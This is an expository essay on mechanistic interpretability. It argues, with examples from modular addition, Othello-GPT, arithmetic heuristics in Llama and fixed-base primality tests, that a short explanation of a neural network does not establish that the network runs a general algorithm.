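# Why a short explanation of a neural network does not show that the network runs a general algorithm

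## What a short explanation of a network claims

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called parameters. Training starts with random values for these parameters and adjusts them slightly, over many examples, until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. The trained network may translate, add numbers or write software, but the people who trained it usually cannot say what steps it takes to get from an input to an output. They can read every parameter, but they cannot work out those steps just by reading several billion numbers.

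Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to recover the steps a trained network carries out. Researchers switch off or overwrite parts of the network and use the effects to work out a procedure that a person could follow. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) observe in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that most methods in the field aim at short descriptions. A short description that accounts for many inputs may not show that the network has learned a general method. Whether it does depends on what the description claims, and about which inputs.

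### Explanations and their lengths

An explanation of a network is a stated procedure that is claimed to reproduce what the network computes, and sometimes how it does so. Its covered inputs are those on which it was fitted to the network or checked against it. Its target domain is the full set of inputs for which generality is claimed.

The set of inputs an explanation covers can be much smaller than its target domain. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) searched four language models for the circuit behind simple arithmetic. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that carries out a task. For each of the four operations, they used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to evaluate it, keeping only prompts that the model answered correctly. For Llama3-8B, they also limited operands and results to numbers between 0 and 1,000, because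 that model reads each such number as a single token, the unit in which a language model takes in text. The circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the whole network's behaviour on a stated set of inputs, averaged 0.96 on a scale where 1 is the whole network and 0 is the network with every component frozen at its average activation. This score was measured on a few hundred prompts, while the target domain of arithmetic is infinite, so it does not establish that the circuit is faithful for arithmetic in general.

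Description length is the number of bits it takes to write something down. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of a 10,000-bit sequence that repeats 0001 from beginning to end. A one-line program prints it. For 10,000 coin tosses, the shortest program will almost certainly have to contain the tosses themselves. Regularity makes the difference, and most regularities have exceptions, so the usual measure has two parts:

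L(H) + L(D | H)

Here L(H) is the length of a hypothesis H, and L(D | H) is the length of the data D for a reader who already has H, in practice the length of the corrections. The sum L(H) + L(D | H) is the length of the two-part code. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the hypothesis that minimizes this length.

Suppose researchers have recorded a network's yes-or-no answers for every whole number from 0 to 1,023. A plain list of the answers takes 1,024 bits. Except on 12 inputs, the network answers yes to multiples of 4 and no to everything else. If that rule takes 60 bits to write, another 10 bits give the number of exceptions, and 10 bits identify each one, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The total is 60 + 10 + 120 = 190 bits, less than a fifth of the list. A more elaborate rule with no exceptions would give a shorter description only if it took fewer than 180 bits, because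 the 10 bits for the number of exceptions would still be needed. The total does not depend on how the network answers for 5,000, which is outside the recorded range. These lengths depend on a language fixed in advance because, as Grünwald points out, the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and quite short in another.

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to networks, with the network's behaviour as the data and the explanation as the hypothesis. The first term then measures how complex the explanation is, and the second measures how much correction it needs to match the network. In ordinary statistics, researchers have to weigh the two terms against each other because their data are noisy. A researcher who can run the network at will does not have this noise, so Gauderis and colleagues first set a limit on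 the error and then look for the least complex explanation within it. They add that faithfulness is always relative to some distribution of inputs.

### Predicting the network and solving the task

People who offer a short explanation of a network often make two claims at once. The first is that the network will give the same output as the explanation on inputs nobody has tried. The second is that the method the explanation describes solves the task, giving the right answer on new inputs. Checking the first claim requires running the network, but the second can be checked without it by comparing the method's answers with the right ones.

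Very small networks show that an explanation can predict what a network does without describing a correct method for the task. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks. One has 10 parameters, takes two numbers and outputs the position of the smaller. It is wrong on about one in 13,000 random inputs, a rate ARC derived from the weights. The network compares two scores, and the difference between them is a linear function of the inputs within each of several wedges of the plane. In two of the wedges the coefficients of the two inputs agree only to about one part in 2¹¹, so the network's dividing line runs slightly off the true line, where the two numbers are equal. The errors lie in the thin sliver between the lines. This explanation predicts the network's outputs, including its mistakes, on inputs that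 nobody ran, so as a method for finding the smaller number it is wrong wherever the network is wrong.

The opposite case comes from the same collection. A network with 432 parameters was trained to find the position of the second-largest of ten numbers, and it is right 95.3% of the time. An algorithm that goes through the list, keeps track of the two largest numbers so far, and reports the position of the smaller one solves the task on every list without ties, but it mispredicts the network's output on nearly one list in twenty. ARC also built a network by hand that performs the task with 99% accuracy, but could not match most of the trained network's hidden neurons to those of the hand-built one.

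A network can have a short explanation and also run a general algorithm, but showing both requires careful checks of rare inputs. *Understanding addition in transformers* identified an uncommon kind of input on which a small addition network did badly, and traced the cause. In the follow-up, *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a network on n-digit addition and verified its algorithm and circuit, including the edge cases.

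Even an explanation that predicted every output correctly would not show how the network computes them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. They call it explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of the difference. When the language model Claude adds 36 and 59, one path inside it estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude outputs a description of the standard method of carrying the 1. That method is a correct way to add and also gives 95, but it does not match the steps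 the network used.

### Tables, heuristics and algorithms

A lookup table stores a separate answer for each input or group of inputs. A heuristic is a rule that gives right answers on some inputs by using a pattern that does not hold for every input. A general algorithm is one procedure that gives the right answer on every input in the target domain.

It can be hard to tell which of these a real network contains. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to produce correct arithmetic answers, and that most of these neurons responded to simple numerical patterns. One neuron activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. The prompt "226 − 68 =" activates several such neurons, each of which slightly raises the score of 158. The researchers matched 91% of the most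 important neurons to heuristics like these and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums.

Other researchers give simpler accounts of how models add. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating these helices. *A geometric calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes one addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that serves both "What is 7 + 9?" and "What is two days after Friday?". These accounts may describe much the same machinery at different levels of detail. "It adds by a helix" is shorter than a list of heuristics, but that does not make it more accurate.

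The claim that a network is "right on every input" has no definite meaning until the inputs are specified. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, defines an algorithm as a finite graph whose edges carry operations on some abstract kind of data, and uses Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor to show why the data must be specified. The textbook version replaces the pair x, y with y, x mod y until y reaches 0. These steps don't specify whether x and y are whole numbers or polynomials, or what "mod" does to them. Similarly, the claim that a network "does addition" doesn't specify what kind of data it adds or what "addition" does to them.

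Language models give a further reason to name the domain. A network with a fixed vocabulary of V tokens and room for at most n of them can receive at most V + V² + … + Vⁿ different inputs. That number is usually enormous but always finite, so a table could list the network's output for every input. On a narrow domain, the table can be small. There are 501,501 additions in which both operands and the sum lie between 0 and 1,000. At 10 bits an answer, a complete table takes about five million bits, well under a megabyte, and Llama3-8B has eight billion parameters in which to store it. A perfect score on all 501,501 sums could therefore come from stored answers or from a procedure for adding. Distinguishing the two would require looking inside the network or testing it on sums outside the table.

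### Compression as a mark of a good explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat shortness as central to explanation, not just convenient for the reader. On their account, explaining a set of observations means exploiting a regularity in them, and a regularity is whatever allows one to write the observations in fewer bits. They therefore equate structure with compressibility. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's position at each moment. They extend this to networks, arguing that training data come from a world that has structure, that a network generalises to the extent that it picks up this structure, and that a good explanation exposes what it picked up. If they are right, shortness and generality have a common source, which would explain why one looks like evidence of the other.

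They qualify the view by noting that only some compressions count as explanations, since a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't help anyone understand it. They also acknowledge that, in some cases, a network's internal workings may consist of memorised answers or collections of faulty heuristics.

In their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) count conciseness, which they define as description length, among the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. But they list it separately from accuracy, the probability that the explanation assigns to the data it was fitted to, and from fruitfulness, the probability that it assigns to data nobody had at the time. They favour compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a short formal guarantee of a network's accuracy, but regard the right measure of simplicity as an open question.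 Bushnaq and colleagues face the same problem in practice. Their method shortens the description of the parameters that a network uses on each input, which they call only a proxy for a short description of the computation. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also lists broad coverage as a separate requirement, alongside faithfulness and legibility, and warns that a circuit can work on one slice of a benchmark and fail elsewhere.

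ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* scores an explanation by adding the surprise in the explanation itself, roughly the number of things that had to "just work out", to the surprise that remains given the explanation. Both are measured in bits, as in the two-part code. The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves take the same inputs and feed a final gate, which outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

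| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so noticing the gate makes each TRUE output less surprising. Noticing the NOT gates alone hardly helps. But the NOT gates and the last pattern together show that one half of the circuit computes the exact negation of the other, so the OR of the two halves is always TRUE.

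ARC scores lookup tables the same way. If a network has memorised facts and no explanation has a lower total surprise than the table, the table is a good enough explanation. *AlgZoo* goes further and counts a network as fully understood when the explanation's total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Its explanation of the 10-parameter network takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons between coefficients, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC judges that this plausibly meets the standard, yet the network still gets one input in 13,000 wrong. A low score is a sign that somebody has understood the network, but the score can be just as low when the network makes mistakes.

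### The inference from short to general

With every step that it needs written out, the argument from a short explanation to a general algorithm runs like this:

1. On the covered inputs, the explanation reproduces the network's outputs with few errors.
2. In a language fixed before anyone saw those outputs, the explanation and its corrections together take far fewer bits than a list of the outputs.
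3. So short a description would almost never fit so many outputs by luck, so it captures a real regularity in the network's behaviour.
4. The network keeps to that regularity on the rest of the target domain.
5. The method that the explanation describes gives the right answer on every input in the target domain.
6. The network gets its outputs by carrying out that method as one procedure, and not from a table or a set of heuristics that happens to agree with it.

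Therefore the network runs a general algorithm for the task.

Arithmetic supports premise 3. In the example of the multiples of 4, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible lists of answers and fewer than 2¹⁹¹ codes of 190 bits or less, so fewer than one list in 2⁸³³ has a code that short, and coin tosses would almost certainly never produce one. But these lists contain only recorded answers, and premise 4 is about answers nobody has recorded. A defender can reply that "multiples of 4" is a shorter rule than "multiples of 4 up to 1,023, and something else after that", and that it would be a strange coincidence if the regularity stopped exactly where the researchers stopped looking. It is reasonable to expect the regularity to continue when nothing about the network or its training makes the covered inputs special.

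Premise 5 is mathematical, so one can prove on paper that carrying gives the right sum without examining a network. Checking Premise 6 requires looking inside the network. The carrying method is short, works for all whole numbers, and gives the same answer as Claude for 36 + 59, but Anthropic found that Claude uses two parallel paths instead.

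## Lookup tables whose entries follow a pattern

A network that only looks up stored answers can still have a very short explanation if those answers follow a pattern. The explanation describes the pattern, which is the same whether the network computes each answer or stores it. Someone who has a short explanation should therefore first check whether it describes a lookup table whose entries follow a pattern.

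### Addition modulo 113

Adding modulo 113 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. If both numbers run from 0 to 112, there are 113² = 12,769 pairs. Each answer takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, so a complete list of answers takes roughly 87,000 bits. One line of the programming language Python fills the same table:

`T = [[(a + b) % 113 for b in range(113)] for a in range(113)]`

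At eight bits per character, this line takes 488 bits.

Imagine two networks that answer all 12,769 pairs correctly. The first stores each answer in a separate neuron. The neuron for 100 and 50, for example, activates only on that pair and raises the score of 37. The second network computes each sum with machinery that all the pairs share. Because the two networks give the same outputs, the shortest description of those outputs is the same for both. The first network's mechanism can also be described briefly. "For every pair a, b, one neuron activates on that pair and raises the score of (a + b) mod 113" is accurate, and it is only about one and a half times as long as the line of Python.

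If someone rewires one neuron of the storing network so that 100 + 50 gives 38, the other 12,768 answers stay the same. In the computing network, no part serves only one pair, so damage to one part affects many sums. The networks also differ on pairs missing from the table. If the builder leaves out the neuron for 100 and 50, the storing network can get that pair right only by chance. The rule (a + b) mod 113 still gives 37, but that rule is part of the researcher's explanation and not of the storing network.

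A single training run can produce both kinds of behaviour. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), which uses the same modulus and split, reports about 3,830 training pairs and 8,939 test pairs. The 2023 network soon answered the training pairs correctly, while its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. After around 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. On the training pairs alone, "(a + b) mod 113" describes the early network's answers as well as the late network's, and in as few bits.

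A table of the training pairs could answer about 30% of the test pairs if the entry for 100 + 50 were also used for 50 + 100. Random guesses on the rest would be right once in 113 times. Late in training, the network was far more accurate than this.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the late network does. For a frequency k, it turns each number a into the angle 2πka/113. It adds the angles for a and b, and then scores every candidate answer c by

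cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency alone would barely separate some answers. At frequency 14, an answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer totals 5 and this wrong one totals about 1.4. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a majority vote across frequencies in two-layer networks that learn the same task.

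Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies from the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five greatly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%. A lookup table would not behave this way, because each of its answers depends on its own cell.

Even this network contains a table, though a much smaller one. Its first layer holds a separate row of values for each of the 113 numbers from 0 to 112, and the sines and cosines of the angles come from those rows. The table has no row for 113 or 200, so the network cannot take those numbers as input. It runs a general algorithm for a target domain of 12,769 pairs, so saying that it "does modular addition" would overstate what it does.

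### A table that a search program could fill

Chess gives a more extreme example. A short program can play perfectly, given unlimited time. From any position, it tries every legal move, every reply to each, and so on to the end of the game, and then picks a move that leads to the best result it can force. A table listing this program's move for every position would be far too large for any computer to store, but it would have a short description, because the program and the rules of chess are enough to generate it.

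The description stays short only if the program breaks ties by a simple rule, such as taking the first move in alphabetical order. Suppose that two moves are equally good in each of a million positions, and that whoever made the table chose between them by tossing a coin. Recording the tosses adds a million bits to the description, even though the moves in the table are just as good.

The table finds the position and gives the move listed next to it, without searching. The search program might need longer than the age of the universe to choose its first move. Description length doesn't count running time or memory, so it treats the table and the search program as equivalent. If a network worked like this table, it would play the move a full search would choose, but it would be wrong to say that it searches.

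### Rules that a short program can write out

Many cases fall between a lookup table and a single procedure. In these cases, a network applies hundreds of small rules that all follow one template. Computational complexity theory, the study of the resources that a task requires, has a precise concept that helps describe these cases.

A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of inputs. A task whose inputs can have any length therefore needs a family of circuits C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, one for each length. The circuits in a family need not have anything in common. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) notes that such families can even solve undecidable problems, which no computer program can solve. For example, circuit Cₙ could ignore its input and output 1 if the nth computer program eventually stops, and 0 if it runs forever. Each circuit is trivial,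 but no program can work out which ones should output 1. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) attributes this power to the family's infinite description length.

Theorists exclude such cases by requiring families to be uniform. A family is uniform if a single Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, outputs Cₙ when given a string of n ones. The usual definition also limits the machine's memory to an amount proportional to log n. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) explains that uniformity rules out "hard-coded" solutions for each input size.

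A uniform family of circuits can add binary numbers. A carry enters position i exactly when some position j to its right has a 1 in both numbers and every position between j and i has a 1 in at least one of them. A circuit can check this for all pairs of positions at once. For 32-bit numbers there are 528 such conditions. Studied one at a time, they would look like unrelated detectors for local patterns, but two nested loops can generate them all, and the same loops can generate the 2,080 conditions for 64-bit numbers.

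There is a good argument for counting such a collection of rules as an algorithm. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many times it can repeat a step before it produces an output. Where a programmer would write a loop, the network needs many copies of the step side by side. Compilers often expand loops into copies in the same way to make programs faster, and the expanded program still counts as running an algorithm. A short description that generates the rules also lets a researcher who has found the rules for half of the positions predict the rules for the other half and check them.

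However, the network does not contain the generator. Training had to get each copy right separately, and one copy can fail while the others work. The collection for 32-bit numbers does not handle 33-bit numbers. If a short generator were enough to make a table an algorithm, the tables for addition modulo 113 and chess would also count, and the distinction between lookup tables and algorithms would disappear. Uniformity doesn't settle the matter for a single trained network either, because it is a property of families of circuits. Any single circuit belongs to some uniform family, since a program can store that circuit and print it when asked for that input size.

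Counting how many inputs each rule covers gives a better answer. The modulo-113 table needs one entry for every input, while the adder's 528 conditions correctly handle all 2⁶⁴ pairs of 32-bit numbers. It is therefore reasonable to call the adder an algorithm for 32-bit addition and not to call the table an algorithm, although both have short generators. Calling the adder an algorithm for numbers of other sizes would require evidence from those sizes.

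McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues collected evidence of that kind in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). They trained transformers and simpler layered networks on addition modulo n for many values of n, both prime and composite. Earlier researchers had found what looked like different algorithms in such networks, but McCracken and colleagues argue that all of them follow one template. The network uses a few frequencies, and each frequency arranges the numbers around a circle in its own order. At frequency 14 and modulus 113, for example, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours. Each neuron responds to a group of neighbours that includes the right answer, and only the right answer fits well at every frequency.

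They also proved how many frequencies are enough in an idealised network that picks its m frequencies at random and weights them equally. The right answer then scores m. With probability at least ρ, it beats every wrong answer by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a probability of 0.9 and a margin of a tenth of the top score, this gives 6 frequencies for n = 113 and 9 for n = 11,300. The number of frequencies in the trained networks also grew roughly like log n, except in networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable table of number representations, which used about n/2.

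A short program could use the template to write out a network for any n, so these networks resemble a uniform family. But the resemblance is between networks produced by many separate training runs, and the network for addition modulo 113 still cannot add modulo 114.

### The board rules of Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Its input is only the list of moves so far, not the board or the rules. A player moves by placing a disc on an empty square so that it and another of the player's discs trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between them. The trapped discs then change colour.

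A short program can generate the rules for legal moves in Othello. It loops over the 60 squares that start empty, the eight directions, and each number of opposing discs that fits in that direction, and it writes one rule for each combination. Each rule requires that the square is empty, that the given number of squares next to it in that direction hold the opponent's discs, and that the square after them holds the player's own. The resulting 960 rules determine every legal placement in any position, and slightly different loops would produce the rules for a larger board.

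Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for rules like these inside the network. Earlier work had suggested that the network first reconstructs the board, then uses the reconstruction to find legal moves, and that individual neurons carry out local rules. One neuron follows the rule that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. The rule doesn't check whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it is a heuristic and will sometimes be wrong.

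Singh and colleagues automated the search with decision trees. A decision tree predicts a value from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. Here the questions were about the state of each square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Using 6,000 games, they fitted a tree to each neuron, with at most four questions in a row. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced well-described neurons with their trees across whole layers, but its performance fell sharply when they instead fixed those neurons at their average activation.

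They then checked whether the rules work separately, as the cells of a table do. For each of the 60 squares, they chose two lines of three squares that can make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons whose trees respond to one of them. When that line made the move legal, the move's probability fell by 0.057 on average. When only the other line did, it fell by 0.031. The contrast was sharper when they left out the 16 squares in the middle of the board. The move then lost more than 99% of its original probability in 7.7% of cases, against 0.76% for the other line. The rules are partly separate, but in most cases the move kept some of its probability after the neurons for it were switched off. Singh and colleagues think this points to other mechanisms that their trees miss.

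Each path through one of these trees has at most four questions, so it cannot test every condition of a rule that has five or more. Of the 960 rules, 428 are that long. A rule about three opposing discs in a row, for example, has five conditions because it also covers the square at each end. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 also fell short of the 70% mark. Some of these neurons may respond to longer rules, and others may take part in computations that no single neuron carries out.

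Singh and colleagues fitted each tree separately, so the trees don't show that the learned rules come from one template. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Jim Maar's 2025 account of his bachelor's thesis, comes closer to providing a generator. Maar defines a family of rules by a tile, a direction, and the number of discs to flip before the line reaches that tile. According to Singh and colleagues, Maar also identified circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next, which they do not consider rule-based. If both accounts are right, a generator for the local rules would describe only part of the network.

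Othello-GPT also makes mistakes that the 960 rules would not. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves over 1,000 games. It stays low for most of the game but rises to 7.1% at move 58. This may be because late boards are nearly full and have more room for long lines, which could make rules with many conditions matter more, but Cao and colleagues did not test this. The errors show that the network's rules are incomplete or inexact, so a short generator for the perfect rules would need corrections to describe this network.

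### Arithmetic heuristics in Llama3-8B

Language models are a less tidy case. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues described a bag of heuristics that Llama3-8B uses for arithmetic on numbers up to 1,000. For each operation, it relies on the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers, which makes 3,200 neurons, or roughly 1.5% of those in the layers. The researchers looked at many activations, drew up a list of patterns, and used a program to compare each neuron with them. Some patterns require an operand or result to lie in a certain range or to leave a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Others require particular digits or equal operands.

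The program counted a neuron as a match if the overlap between the prompts that most activated it and the prompts predicted by a pattern was greater than 0.6. The 91% match rate means that most of the important neurons respond roughly as some simple pattern predicts. It does not mean that the patterns account for 91% of the model's answers.

The researchers found evidence that the heuristics matter by switching them off. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts it applies to by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy on other prompts by less. Most prompts fit several heuristics, so the remaining ones could often still produce the right answer.

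Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching heuristic neurons on average, but the neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. The model had rules for these prompts, but their combined support was too weak to produce the right answer, so its errors don't look like those of a table with missing cells.

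Whether such a collection amounts to an algorithm depends on how the rules combine. In the earlier example, 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron favours results between 150 and 180. If other neurons favoured results ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would remain, and a neuron for results that leave remainder 2 after division by 3 would single out 158. A complete set of such rules could identify every answer exactly, much as the frequencies do in modular addition, and a short program could list the rules. Nikankin and colleagues did not show that the model's rules form a complete set, and its errors suggest that they don't.

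Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose in *Modular Arithmetic* that the heuristics are parts of a method that works digit by digit. They looked for groups of neurons that respond to the units, tens or hundreds digits, then copied the activations of one group from one addition into another. For example, copying the units group from 261 + 512 (773) into 347 + 231 (578) can change the answer to 573, replacing only the last digit. In Llama 3 8B, these replacements changed the answer as intended in 51% of additions for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

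In a small exploratory check, they also found that neurons tend to be in the group for the digit their heuristic concerns. For example, a neuron for even results was in the units group, and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. If this holds more widely, "add the digits in each position" would be a short generator for many of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found.

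Carrying is the weak point of this proposal. Baeumel and colleagues identified the groups using only problems without carries. When they copied in units that should have produced a carry, the answer without the carry (572 instead of 582 in their example) gained the most probability. They suggest that other mechanisms handle carries. The digit groups also included about 60% of the neurons in a layer on average, so they are a much less compact explanation than a few hundred heuristic neurons. Adding each position separately gives wrong sums whenever there is a carry, so the short generator does not yet describe a general method of addition.

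### The same neurons for symbols, text and code

A table could also be tied to the wording of a question, so that the model would need separate entries for the same sum written as "7 + 5 =", as a story about apples and as a line of Python. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested this in three Llama 3 models, including the 8-billion-parameter model. For each operation and format, the researchers ranked neurons by importance using 100 prompts that the model had answered correctly. The three formats overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, and lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format.

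For problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, they then copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction when the failed problem was in symbols, and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

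These results are evidence against a separate table for each wording. They don't show that the shared part computes the answer, because a single table of sums used for all three formats would pass the same test. The copied activations came from a run on the same numbers in which the model had answered correctly. They also came from late layers, and in some of those layers a simple classifier can already read the answer. Copying them may therefore have supplied the answer itself, in whatever form the model had produced it.

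The neurons' roles were also less stable than their importance. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same kinds of heuristic in all three formats. The share was highest for addition, at 53.9%, and lowest for multiplication, at 20.1%. Partial agreement was higher. The kinds of heuristic that a neuron matched in two formats overlapped by 0.75 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the neurons largely keep their functions. The exact matches support the weaker claim that the same neurons remain important, but the simple label for what each one does often changes.

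The study left the earlier layers intact, along with attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Any procedure in those parts would have kept running during the tests. Finding heuristics also does not rule out an exact method elsewhere in the same model. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which studies how models compare quantities such as lengths in different units, makes this point about its own results.

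## Short rules that work on the covered inputs and fail beyond them

A short rule can match a network on every covered input by relying on a regularity that ends just beyond those inputs. Unlike a lookup table, the rule still produces answers where the regularity fails, and its wrong answers look no different from its right ones. So after ruling out a lookup table, we still need to know which regularity the rule depends on and how far it extends.

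### Primality tests with fixed bases

Mathematicians know exactly where some tests for prime numbers first fail. These tests use a chosen whole number a, called the base. By Fermat's little theorem, if n is prime and does not divide a, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. A stronger version of the test also looks at how the power reaches 1:

1. Write n − 1 as 2ˢd, where d is odd.
2. Find the remainder of aᵈ after division by n. Square it s − 1 times, taking the remainder each time, to get s remainders in all.
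3. The number n passes if the first remainder is 1 or if any of the remainders is n − 1.

Every odd prime n that does not divide a passes the strong probable prime test to base a, because when n is prime, 1 and n − 1 are the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1 when divided by n. Most composite numbers fail, and those that pass are called strong pseudoprimes to base a.

With base 2, for example, 341 = 11 × 31 fails the test. Here n − 1 is 2² × 85, and dividing 2⁸⁵ and 2¹⁷⁰ by 341 leaves remainders of 32 and 1. The first is not 1, and neither is 340. But 2,047 = 23 × 89 passes. Dividing 2¹¹ = 2,048 by 2,047 leaves remainder 1. Half of 2,046 is 1,023, which is a multiple of 11, so 2¹⁰²³ also leaves remainder 1. *Strengthening the Baillie-PSW primality test* (2020) lists the first ten strong pseudoprimes to base 2, which run from 2,047 to 52,633.

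If a network runs the base-2 test, a researcher who checks it on every odd number from 3 to 2,045 will find all 1,022 answers correct. The first mistake comes at the next odd number, 2,047. Random checks over a wider range would probably miss the problem too. The network is wrong on only ten of the roughly 26,300 odd numbers up to 52,633, so a random sample of 100 has about a 96% chance of containing none of them.

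If n must pass the test for several bases, the first failure occurs at a larger number. With bases 2 and 3, the first failure is 1,373,653, as *A primality test for Kpⁿ+1 numbers* (2010) confirms. Sorenson and Webster (2015), in *Strong Pseudoprimes to Twelve Prime Bases*, credit Pomerance, Selfridge and Wagstaff with the values for two, three and four prime bases, and add those for twelve and thirteen.

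| Bases | First composite number that passes for all of them |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,047 |
| 2, 3 | 1,373,653 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 25,326,001 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 3,215,031,751 |
| The first 9, 10 or 11 primes | 3,825,123,056,546,413,051 |
| The first 12 primes | 318,665,857,834,031,151,167,461 |
| The first 13 primes | 3,317,044,064,679,887,385,961,981 |

Each of these bases takes at most six bits to write, so going from one base to four adds at most 18 bits and makes the range about 1.6 million times as wide. The tenth and eleventh bases also add bits but do not widen the range.

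A Python program that runs the primality test with bases 2, 3, 5 and 7 fits in 200 characters, or 1,600 bits. It gives the right answer for every odd number from 9 to 3,215,031,749, so it needs no corrections on that range. A plain list of those answers would take about 1.6 billion bits, a million times as many. By the standard of the two-part code, the program is a very good explanation of the covered inputs. But it wrongly classifies the next odd number, 3,215,031,751, which equals 151 × 751 × 28,351, as prime.

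No list of bases is long enough to prevent this. PrimePages' *Finding primes & proving primality* notes that no finite set of bases works for all integers. This follows from a theorem about the smallest base for which a composite number n fails. For infinitely many composite n, that base is larger than

(ln n)^(1/(3 ln ln ln n))

This bound grows very slowly but without limit, so it eventually exceeds the largest base on any finite list. Some composite number then passes the test for every base on that list.

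The base-2 test applies the same procedure to every number and happens to agree with primality up to 2,046. It contains no cut-off, so the argument that a rule with a cut-off is longer than the same rule without one doesn't apply.

Choosing the shortest explanation doesn't help either. Trying every possible divisor is a fully general way to test for primes, and `all(n%i for i in range(2,n))` does it in 28 characters. Up to 2,045, this code is a shorter description of the imaginary network's answers than the test the network actually runs. But a researcher who chose it as the explanation would wrongly predict that the network classifies 2,047 as composite.

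Small changes to the program can make it work for all integers. No fixed list of bases catches every composite number, but Rabin proved that a composite number passes for at most a quarter of the bases below it. If the program draws 20 new bases at random for each number, a composite number of any size has less than one chance in a trillion of passing for all 20.

Another version, known as Miller's test, tries every base up to 2(ln n)², which is 116 for 2,047 and 958 for numbers near 3.2 billion. For decades, the proof that it is correct assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved in November 2026 with Anthropic's Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that four computer checks of the proof finished without errors. Miller's test is therefore right for every odd number. It differs from the program that fails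 at 3,215,031,751 only in the part that chooses the bases, by a few dozen characters at most.

### A bracket counter that takes an average

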